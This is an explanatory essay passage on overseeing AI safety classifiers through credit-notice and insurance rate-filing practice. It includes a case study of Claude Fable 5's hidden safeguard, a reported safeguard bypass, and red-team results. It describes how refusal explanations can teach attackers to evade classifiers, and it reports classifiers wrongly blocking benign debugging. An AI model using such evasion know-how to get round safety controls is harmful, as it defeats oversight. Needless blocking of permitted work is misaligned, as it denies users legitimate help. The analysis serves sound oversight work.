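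A justification appeals to a standard that other people can judge, such as "we don't lend to people whose repayments would exceed half their income." It can be persuasive even if it misstates how the decision was made. If the model's decision actually depended on the applicant's postcode, a well-written paragraph about repayments would make the notice worse, because the applicant would dispute the wrong reason.

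This mistake is easy to make with classifiers that write out their reasoning, because that reasoning may not have produced the verdict. When researchers deleted the rule that a text broke, DynaGuard usually still blocked the text. A notice citing only that rule would have sounded justified without identifying what kept the text blocked. An overseer needs an accurate description to learn what a control responds to, and a justification to decide whether it should respond to that.

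### What a blocked user could be told

Few people would want a 30-day letter about a blocked chatbot request, but the credit standard for reasons could apply on a much shorter timescale. Take the toy classifier, which blocks requests for a procedure involving a dangerous material unless they mention a job or course. A chemistry student who didn't mention a course could receive any of these messages:

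| Message | Specific enough for credit? | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Your request violated our policies." | No, it cites only internal standards | Almost nothing |
| "Your request scored 0.77, and the limit is 0.5." | No, it gives only a failing score | Whether each new wording gets closer to the limit |
| "Your request asked for a procedure and named a dangerous material." | Yes | Which features count against a request |
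| "We would have answered if you had mentioned a course." | Yes, and it adds a counterfactual | How to get through |

The third message is accurate because those two features raised the score. It would also help the student, who could ask for an explanation of the reaction instead of a procedure, or appeal by arguing that the material isn't dangerous in the quantity used.

A production classifier reads free text and has no list of named features, so its developer would have to construct the reasons. The developer could name the policy category and the passage that seems to have triggered the block, then test the claim by removing the passage and rerunning the request. If the score hardly changes, the passage was probably not a principal reason, unless another passage overlaps with it in content. Each refusal would take extra computation, but the total would be small at a refusal rate of one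 in 2,000.

The credit rules offer a sensible way to handle safety systems with several stages. When a lender combines a score with a human review, the reasons for a refusal must come from whichever part the applicant failed. If the score puts the applicant in a gray band and a reviewer then refuses, the reasons must come from both. In Google's design, the reason would have to come from the probe whenever its score alone decided the case. In Anthropic's, it would have to come from both the probe and the second classifier, because the refusal depends on their combined score. An explanation written by the second classifier alone could be wrong, and a probe cannot produce text to correct it.

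The credit rules are a poor fit for steering vectors, which may change an answer without refusing anything. The user gets a reply and has no obvious reason to ask for an explanation. A developer could still disclose that steering was active and compare the answer with an unsteered one for an overseer. Disclosure of steering became an issue with Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

### Do reasons help people evade a control?

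The main objection to explaining a safety decision is that the explanation will help the next attacker. This is less of a problem in credit, where many of the reasons concern things that affect repayment. An applicant who is told their debt is too high and pays some of it off becomes a safer borrower, whereas someone who learns to add "for my chemistry course" to a request for a weapon is as dangerous as before. Explanations are therefore most dangerous when a control relies on features that are easy to change without changing the underlying risk. Relying on such features is a weakness even if the reasons are kept secret, since attackers may discover them by trial and error.

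Attackers can learn from a refusal even when the company gives no reason for it, as Anthropic's test of real-time blocking showed. To prevent this, the company would have to hide the refusal itself, and then a legitimate user wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong.

A US bank that files a suspicious activity report with the government may not tell the customer about it. This rule seems to support secrecy, and it makes sense because a money launderer who knew about the report could move the money or destroy evidence. Many banks go further and refuse to explain why they closed or froze an account, reasoning that any explanation would reveal the report.

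NCLC argues that this goes beyond what the law requires. Banks may not disclose the report's existence, but they may respond to complaints about a closed account, and NCLC wants regulators to confirm that banks can describe the activity that raised concern. No law generally requires a bank to close an account because it filed a report, so explaining a closure need not reveal one. A reason to explain closures consistently is that if a bank explained only those where it had filed no report, its silence about the others would reveal that it had filed one.

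Withholding reasons mostly harms people who have done nothing wrong. A sample of the largest banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports, according to figures NCLC cites from the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. Law enforcement gave feedback on a median of 4% of those reports. Investigators may use a report without giving feedback or lack the time to pursue it, so the institute goes too far when it infers that 90% to 95% of the people reported were probably innocent. But only about one alert in 25 led to a report, so an alert is weak evidence against a customer. In 2022, the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people for improperly freezing or closing accounts, largely on the basis of an automated fraud detection system.

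An AI company could draw the line in a similar place. It might tell a user that it blocked a request for asking how to make a toxic chemical, but not disclose an investigation or a report to the police. It could also withhold the score, the threshold and any counterfactual that would show the user how to get past the control. The user would have a specific reason to dispute, and a reviewer with access to the full record could decide the appeal.

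The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets is a better model for handling the withheld details than leaving the decision to the company. The developer would give the scores and counterfactuals to an independent authority, which would decide what the user could safely see. Such authorities already exist in credit and data protection, but for most chatbot refusals no outside body has the job of receiving that information, so the company that built the control also decides how much of the explanation is too dangerous to share.

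## Filing a model with a regulator: the practice in insurance

An AI company can keep the details of its safety controls private, but a US insurer that wants to change its prices usually has to submit a rate filing to a state regulator, with the proposed prices and the evidence for them. Many filings now include predictive models, so insurance regulators have years of practice reviewing models they didn't build.

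### The legal test and its timing

State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a guide for reviewers, state laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate gives the insurer an unreasonable profit, and an inadequate one may leave it unable to pay claims. A rate is unfairly discriminatory if customers with the same risk pay different prices. An insurer may generally charge young drivers more if insuring them costs more.

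States also differ in when an insurer may start using a new rate, as NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers’ Compensation, Title* (2025) shows:

- **Prior approval:** the insurer waits for the regulator's consent. In some states, silence for a set number of days counts as consent.
- **File and use:** the insurer files first and can then charge the rate, sometimes after a waiting period.
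- **Use and file:** the insurer charges the rate first and files within a set number of days.
- **Flex rating:** only changes above a set percentage need prior approval.

Prior approval lets a regulator stop an unlawful price before anyone pays it, while under use and file, customers may already have paid by the time a reviewer objects. Some legislators still prefer use and file, which is faster. In July 2026, NCOIL (2026), an organization of state legislators who work on insurance, re-adopted a model bill that would introduce use and file for personal insurance and end rate filing for commercial insurance.

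### From factors to trees

Suppose a rating plan has a base rate of $500, a factor of 1.2 for drivers under 25 and a factor of 0.9 for cars with automatic braking. A 22-year-old with such a car pays 500 × 1.2 × 0.9 = $540. A reviewer can question each number separately. For example, if drivers under 25 cost the insurer only 10% more than otherwise similar drivers, the factor of 1.2 is too high.

Insurers often estimate such factors with a generalized linear model (GLM), which fits them all together so that overlapping factors don't count the same risk twice. In its usual form for pricing, the GLM adds up coefficients and converts the sum into a price:

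exp(6.215 + 0.182 − 0.105) ≈ 540

The factor of 1.2 is exp(0.182). The software also estimates how uncertain each coefficient is. If 0.182 has a standard error of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from 0.99 to 1.46, so the data are consistent with no surcharge. If age had no effect, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero would be about 7%. This probability is the p-value, and the NAIC advises reviewers to question p-values above 5%.

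Some insurers now use tree-based models. A decision tree sorts policies with a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends at a leaf holding a number. A gradient boosting machine adds up the numbers from many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. With 300 trees and up to four questions on each path, the model has as many as 4,800 leaves. For the 22-year-old's price to rise from $500 to $540, the 300 numbers for that policy have to add up to 0.077, an average of about 0.0003 each. Age might appear in half the trees and have a different effect in each, depending on the car or the zip code. The reviewer can no longer point to one number and ask why young drivers pay 20% more.

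### What the NAIC tells reviewers to obtain

For GLMs, the NAIC lists 79 pieces of information that a reviewer may need, by the count of NAIC (2021). Each has a level of importance. Reviewers need level 1 items to begin, while they typically request level 4 items only if they seriously suspect that the rates fail the legal test. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) adapts the list to tree-based models:

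| Question | GLM | Tree-based model |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work? | Formula and assumed distribution of losses | Number and depth of trees, sampling settings, learning rate |
| Does a variable matter? | Coefficient, confidence interval, p-value | Plot of each variable's importance |
| Why does it raise or lower the price? | Rational explanation (level 3) | Plot and rational explanation (level 1) |
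| Can the reviewer reproduce a result? | All the coefficients | All the tree diagrams, equivalent if-else statements, or a table of every combination |

The explanation of each variable moved from level 3 to level 1, presumably because a reviewer can see the direction of an effect in a GLM's coefficients but not in hundreds of trees. Some of the plots that replace the coefficients assume that variables are independent, so they can include unrealistic customers, as Shapley values sometimes do in credit. The appendix also gives rules of thumb, such as treating a tree depth of eight or more as extremely high. These help a reviewer spot an unusual model, but a model with ordinary settings can still produce unlawful prices.

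Reviewers can also ask which variables the insurer tried and rejected, a level 4 item for both kinds of model. If an insurer tests 1,000 useless variables, about one will have a p-value of 0.001 or less by chance. A reviewer who sees only that variable will think the evidence is strong. A safety classifier will similarly look better than it is if its developer trained 100 versions and reports only the best one's results on the data used to choose it.

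Insurers objected to a draft of the 2020 guide. *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, argued that regulators had no legal basis for demanding proof of causation or testing every factor for its effects on protected groups. The adopted guide leaves the legal standards unchanged and describes proof of causation as "neither practical nor expected." A reviewer can still examine a variable more closely if the insurer can't give a rational explanation for it.

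By late 2021, NAIC staff had reviewed tree-based models and neural networks without any guidance written for them, according to NAIC (2021). NAIC (2024) lists additional appendices, but none for neural networks, the type of model behind most of the safety classifiers discussed above.

### Allstate's filing in Maryland

In 2013, the insurer Allstate asked Maryland to approve new car insurance prices. A new risk model indicated that nearly all its customers there were paying the wrong amount. Allstate didn't want to correct the prices all at once, because large increases might drive customers away. It proposed to move each customer toward the indicated price using a personal factor from a 1,101-page table. The factors were based partly on a "retention model" that estimated how customers would react to a price change.

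Maryland's regulators asked for more data, and Allstate supplied the current, indicated and proposed premiums for 92,792 policies. The state rejected the plan in May 2014, objecting in its denial letter that Allstate was not limiting increases in a way that "treats all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally" (The Markup, 2020).

The news organization The Markup and Consumer Reports later used these data to work out how the plan would have treated customers. They excluded 70 policies and divided the rest into three groups: 48,700 with a decrease or no change, 42,191 with an increase of up to about 5%, and 1,831 with an increase of 9.5% to 20%. They then trained a decision tree with a depth of three on 80% of the policies and used it to predict the group of each remaining policy.

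The tree was right 99.69% of the time. Large increases were so rare that it could have missed all of them and still been right about 98% of the time, but it found 356 of the 366 in the test data. How much a customer already paid mattered most. Nobody who paid less than $1,883.97 for six months would have had a large increase. Customers who paid more than that, and whose indicated increase was at least $381, would usually have had one. The rule had 200 exceptions, so it only approximates Allstate's method.

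Three customers from the filing illustrate the result. The last row compares the proposed premium with the one that Allstate's own risk model indicated:

| | 32-year-old man | 32-year-old man | 36-year-old man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current premium | $2,617 | $814 | about $7,520 |
| Indicated change | +21.7% | +21.8% | about −50% |
| Proposed change | +20.0% | +4.8% | −0.3% |
| Proposed premium as a share of the indicated one | 99% | 86% | about 200% |

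More than half of the customers were due a discount, but none would have received a discount of more than half a percent. The missing discounts came to over $10.5 million in the first six months.

Allstate called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect, and said its aim was to minimize disruption. Gradual change is a reasonable aim, and even a uniform 5% cap on increases would temporarily keep some prices below the indicated level. Maryland objected that the cap varied between customers for reasons unrelated to risk. The NAIC's appendix on tree-based models now warns reviewers that softening price changes can weaken the link between premium and expected cost, and that some states may consider this unfairly discriminatory.

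In Georgia, Allstate argued that regulators should approve its algorithm because it used only variables they had approved before, and because its changes were revenue neutral, with increases and decreases balancing out. Georgia rejected the plan. Lawful variables can still combine to produce an unlawful price, and a revenue-neutral plan can still overcharge individual customers, including one man who would have paid twice the indicated premium.

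Maryland's public records list the filing as "withdrawn," although Allstate withdrew it after the state had sent its denial letter. In 2015, Allstate told Louisiana's regulators that no state had disapproved the method. Louisiana didn't allow it either, but Allstate had plans with retention models in at least 10 other states in 2020. New Mexico's officials didn't know whether Allstate's plan there had one in 2016, because they had approved the filing without review. By 2022, regulators in 18 states and Washington, D.C. had declared this kind of pricing illegal, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022).

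The journalists needed the outcome for each customer, not the retention model or an explanation of its variables. Of the hundreds of Allstate filings they examined, only this one included those outcomes, because a reviewer had asked for them. The 1,101-page table was a complete record of the factors, but nobody could have learned the pattern by reading it.

### Testing outcomes for protected groups

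Maryland's test compares price with risk, so a variable that predicts claims can pass even if it mostly raises prices for one racial group. Colorado and New York now expect insurers to look for such effects.

Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, covers outside data about consumers, such as credit or shopping records, and models that use these data. An insurer breaks the law if its use of such data is correlated with a protected characteristic such as race and produces disproportionately negative outcomes for a group defined by it, beyond what the connection with insurance costs justifies. The state's governance regulation requires insurers to document and oversee such models. It first applied to life insurers, in November 2023, and the state extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025.

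In September 2023, Colorado also published a draft regulation on testing in life insurance. Because insurers often don't know applicants' race, they would estimate it from names and addresses. They would then compare approval rates by race, allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points, such as 80% approval for white applicants and 73% for Black applicants, would require further tests to find the variables responsible.

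Errors in estimating race can hide a gap between two groups' approval rates. If the groups are the same size and the estimate is wrong for 20% of the people in each, the measured approval rates become 78.6% and 74.4%. The gap shrinks to 4.2 points, which is below the limit.

New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, sets out three steps but no fixed limit on the size of the effect. The insurer first checks whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it must find a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect. Even with such a reason, it must search for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. If a chatbot company's classifier wrongly blocked messages in one dialect more often than in others, the company could apply the third step by looking for a fairer classifier that is about as accurate.

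### The position in late 2026

Regulators are also reviewing how insurers manage AI in general. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI at its fall 2023 meeting (Steadman, Butler and colleagues, 2023). Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written program for governing AI, including who is responsible, how they test models and how they supervise suppliers. The bulletin has effect only in states that issue it. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had done so, according to Mills (2026) in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*.

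The NAIC developed a set of questions for examiners to check whether insurers follow their own programs. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* lists the tool's four parts, which cover the extent of AI use, governance, high-risk systems and data. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is broadening it. In August, regulators renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to avoid confusion about its purpose. It is not a certification, a rating or a law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). Regulators planned two rounds of public comment before considering version 7.0 for adoption at the fall meeting.

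Unlike a rate filing, the supplement lets an examiner ask about systems already in use, including ones that don't set prices. It doesn't require an insurer to get approval before using a system. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) explains that participation may still be mandatory and that states will rely on their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential.

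Insurers often buy models from vendors but remain responsible for them. Under New York's letter, an insurer can't rely solely on a vendor's assurance that its model doesn't discriminate. The NAIC tells reviewers to identify the vendor and version of any model that feeds into the main one, and to examine both the same way. They can examine the input model less thoroughly if the state has already approved it, although past approval doesn't guarantee that it will be approved again. In late 2025, an NAIC working group proposed that data and model vendors register directly with regulators.

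State practice is still changing. In November 2026, California's insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### A filing for a safety classifier

AI developers don't routinely file safety classifiers for approval in this way, although one for Claude Fable 5 came under government review in 2026. If they did, a filing could adapt most of the parts that insurers already submit:

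| Part | Insurer | Developer of a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Manual for calculating prices | Written policy and the action taken at each score |
| Model | Type, data, variables and settings | Base model, training examples, annotators' guide, number of versions trained |
| Bought components | Vendor, version and contact person | The same, for any licensed model or classifier |
| Adjustments | Reasons for departing from the indicated prices | Thresholds the tests favored, thresholds in use, reasons for any difference |
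| Sample records | 5 to 10 records with the model's predictions | 5 to 10 exchanges with the score at each stage, and access to test others |
| Outcomes | Predicted and actual losses | Misses by policy category, false positives by group of users |
| Disruption | Changes in existing customers' premiums | Requests that the new version treats differently from the old one |

The disruption analysis would identify the exchanges that a new version of a classifier treats differently, which an ordinary test report might omit. Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions on the same million exchanges, and each blocks 500. The refusal rate is unchanged at 0.05%, just as Allstate's total revenue would have been unchanged. But if only 300 of the blocked exchanges are the same, the new version blocks 200 that the old one allowed and allows 200 that the old one blocked. If 120 of the newly blocked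 exchanges come from chemists, who account for 10,000 of the million, a chemist's request is about 150 times as likely as anyone else's to be newly blocked. A reviewer should also read the 200 newly allowed exchanges, which could include attacks.

The reviewer could then repeat what the journalists did in Maryland by fitting a small decision tree to the classifier's decisions. The inputs might be the subject, the length of the request, the language and whether the user mentioned a job. If a tree with three questions predicts most refusals, the reviewer has a readable approximation of the rule and can ask the developer to defend it. This works only for features that someone thought to record, so a tree without a column for ciphers would not show that the classifier blocks them.

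The *Predictive Modeling Checklist* from Arizona's insurance regulator, DIFI, has insurers file a model separately from the rates that depend on it. A developer could similarly file the classifier once and file each threshold change separately. The reviewer would then see the policy choice without searching through hundreds of pages about training.

### Difficulties of reviewing safety controls this way

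Insurance regulators already have too few people for this work. Many state departments have no actuaries of their own, and some laws require a response within 30 days. In a draft manual for its review staff, the NAIC (2025) proposed that they help only with models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors operating in at least 10 states, with some exceptions. They would take on at most two new models per state each month. The staff don't recommend approval or rejection, and they don't test for unequal effects on protected groups. There are far fewer leading AI developers than insurers, so a single national office might keep up with the filings. But it would have to compete with the companies it reviewed to hire people who understand language models.

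Confidentiality limits what anyone outside the regulator can check. The NAIC's reviews are available only to regulators, and Georgia declined to explain in detail why it had rejected Allstate's plan. The developer of a safety classifier has better grounds for secrecy than an insurer, but could still publish its policy, its error rates for different groups and the regulator's decision without helping attackers much. Publishing the decision matters even if everything else stays secret, because otherwise a company can describe a rejected control as withdrawn.

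Frequent updates are a bigger problem. An insurer can wait a month to change its prices, but a developer that discovers a new attack may need to block it within a day. One possible compromise, modeled on flex rating, would let the developer make small changes at once and file them afterwards, but require prior approval for any change that raised the miss rate or any group's false-positive rate beyond a set limit. Emergency restrictions could also take effect immediately and expire unless the regulator approved them. The scheme would work better for false positives than for misses, which are much harder to count.

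The hardest part of insurance regulation to copy is the legal test that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. These terms seem to have equivalents for classifiers. An excessive classifier would block too many harmless requests, an inadequate one would miss too many harmful ones, and an unfairly discriminatory one would treat equally risky requests differently. In insurance, all three terms depend on expected costs, which regulators can compare with the claims that insurers later pay. There is no similar record of the harm a classifier prevented, and no law determines how many chemists it may wrongly refuse in order to stop one attack. A legislature could set limits for particular groups of users and kinds of harm. Until one does, a reviewer would have no agreed basis for rejecting a filing unless it was incomplete.

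## Claude Fable 5: a hidden safeguard and a classifier under government review

In June 2026, Anthropic changed two safeguards on the same model within three weeks, one after users protested and the other after the US government restricted the model's export. It had released the model on June 9 in two versions with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted cybersecurity partners.

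### A safeguard that users couldn't see

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When one of them flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happens.

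Only Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety report on the two versions, described a fourth safeguard. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure that trains them or designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the original passage, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had copied it. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively than it could, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user." The passage listed three methods: modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

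A few customers could have been heavily affected despite the low average. If they received nearly all the weakened answers, about 30% of their requests would have been affected if they produced 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they produced 1%.

Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers building similarly risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the company expected some developers to ignore that rule.

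The passage disclosed that a control existed but gave an overseer almost no way to test it. It introduced the three methods with "such as," so there could have been others. It gave no error rate, and no layer, strength or contrast examples for the steering vectors. Only Anthropic could run the same request with the safeguard on and off. That comparison matters because, according to the revised system card, early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of apparent distress. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase those signs. A customer who ran into such a failure could not have distinguished it from an ordinary mistake.

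### Narrow and hidden, or broad and visible

Critics began protesting within hours, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that they included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage." By the end of June 10, Anthropic had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over flagged requests, as it did for the other three subjects. Software that calls the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal.

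Anthropic explained why it originally hid the safeguard in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said that a hidden one can target requests more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly "with very few false positives." Goldman quotes Anthropic's warning that false positives might increase as it refined the visible classifiers.

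The argument about probing is good, because attackers learn from each refusal. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a slightly worse answer gives an automated attack no clear signal to follow. Commenters disagreed about how long this would work. One expected a well-resourced rival to recognize the pattern within hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full-strength answers might not easily spot the weakened ones.

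The essay's main objection is that a hidden safeguard also doesn't tell wrongly flagged users that they were flagged. Complaints about visible blocks have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise, but people can't report or contest an error they don't know about. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard without anyone outside noticing. The essay describes AI safety researchers who were reluctant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard.

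One commenter's experience after the reversal supports this objection. While checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, the commenter received a notice that the session had switched to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

The choice between a hidden and a visible safeguard depends on how many mistakes each makes and how much damage each mistake does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden safeguard weakens 300 answers in a million, 30 of them by mistake. A visible safeguard broad enough to withstand probing catches the same 270 intended targets but also flags 2,700 harmless requests, so it makes 90 times as many mistakes. A user who knows that a fallback model answered loses only the difference in quality between two capable models and can rephrase the request or complain, while a user who doesn't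 know might spend weeks building on a weakened answer. If a hidden mistake does more than 90 times as much damage as a visible one, the visible safeguard is better. With a visible safeguard, everyone else in the field also doesn't have to wonder whether their answers were weakened.

Only the developer of a hidden safeguard can find out whether it has made 30 mistakes or 300. Anthropic could have answered part of the objection by letting an outside evaluator examine the flagged requests and publish the error rate, but it mentioned no such check in the system card passage.

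Making the safeguard visible didn't settle whether Anthropic should withhold this help at all. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it didn't fully address the broken trust.

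A US lender could not treat an applicant this way, because it must disclose a refusal and give specific reasons for it. The visible fallback discloses the refusal, but a category such as "cybersecurity" is less specific than the reasons a lender must give.

### The government steps in

On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

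Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It argued that other public models had the same capability, and that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

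Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration, by contrast, believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the directive itself gave a broader reason, which was officials' fear that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models.

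Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of organizations to use it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick said "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners." His approval seems to have depended more on who the users were than on any classifier. Fable 5, which anyone could use, returned with a retrained classifier on July 1, the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls.

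### Who tested the safeguards

Fable 5 had gone through a lot of testing before its release. These are some of the results that Anthropic published in the system card for the cybersecurity safeguards:

| Tester | System tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Bypass for single questions within hours; later, some steps of longer tasks |
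| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two bypasses, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more on another | Several bypasses for particular tasks, none that worked on most tasks |
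| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known bypass methods | No harmful single request answered |

About 98% of the bug-bounty attempts targeted a stand-in for Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledges that the stand-in's probe was not identical to Fable 5's, and that participants couldn't use highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Real attackers may be able to do both.

Within hours, the UK institute found a way to get single questions answered, while the unnamed partner got no harmful answers. The partner's bypass methods were already public, and a classifier can do well against known methods but fail against a new one. An overseer who saw only the partner's result would have been far too confident in the classifier.

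Anthropic also said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This is vague, but an overseer can compare it with the results. The UK institute made progress in less time, though it couldn't yet complete long tasks reliably. According to Anthropic's June 12 statement, the US government had also taken part in testing before the launch. This did not prevent the directive three days after the release.

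During the suspension, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong." The announcement doesn't describe CAISI's methods, how long it spent or what error rates it found, and readers get CAISI's opinion secondhand from the company whose safeguards it tested. The opinion also doesn't explain why Fable 5 could return with the new classifier but not with the old one. If the original safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, something else must have determined that decision.

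### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behavior described in Amazon's report, and announced that it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show what share of all harmful cybersecurity requests the classifier blocks or how well it would do against a different technique. The announcement also leaves out the number of attempts. One failure in 200 would give a block rate of 99.5%, but the true miss rate could still be above 2%.

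It also matters whether the test cases were new, because a repair may work only for the versions of the attack used in training. A better test would use variations written by people who hadn't seen the training data.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. Other defenses might catch someone who tried that often, since Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well those defenses work.

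### The standard behind the approval

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick on June 18 to explain the directive. They wanted to know which technical evaluations supported it, who had prepared them, whether other models had the same capability, and what the specific criteria were for restoring access.

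As reported, the letters that restored access contain no such criteria. After the partial approval of June 26, Axios wrote that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns, and called the directive part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. Spencer Fane lists three commitments from Lutnick's June 30 letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. A company could keep all three commitments whether its classifier missed 1% of harmful requests or 20%.

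Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. When it builds safeguards in response to serious bypasses, it promised to share them for independent testing. Earlier access should give evaluators more time, but they will still need a standard for judging the results.

The Commerce Department had the independence and power that bank validators sometimes lack, and Anthropic retrained the classifier. But a bank's validation report would record the tests, the model's known limits and the conditions of approval. An insurer in a prior-approval state would have filed its evidence before launch, and the reviewer would have applied a legal test that existed before the dispute.

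### A scale for the severity of bypasses

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
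- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The four scores together give a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

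Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw when no other tool could. The same bypass would now be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic found that several less capable models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. If so, the bypass that led to a 19-day suspension added no capability and would be rated CJS-0. That rating would not by itself show that the government overreacted, because the scale measures what a bypass adds to existing tools, while the directive was about who might use the model. Officials could accept the rating and still object to foreign military intelligence having access.

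The result also depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. A developer scoring bypasses of its own model could make the capability gain look small by choosing a strong rival model for comparison. The rule against lowering a level wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only after scoring. An independent scorer, or a list of comparison models fixed in advance, would help.

According to the same publication, the cybersecurity classifiers should block all prohibited uses and all high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes. Anthropic expects them to allow many lower-risk uses but block a large fraction as a safety margin. They aren't meant to block benign uses such as debugging. An overseer can write test requests for each category and compare the classifiers' decisions with these expectations.

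Fable 5 is allowed to look for software flaws that other widely available models can find, but not for flaws that only it can find. When a competitor releases a better model, some forbidden requests therefore become permitted without anyone editing the list. The classifier will keep blocking them until Anthropic changes it.

### What wider blocking cost users

Anthropic acknowledged that the retrained classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so at least some of these blocks were errors by the company's own standard.

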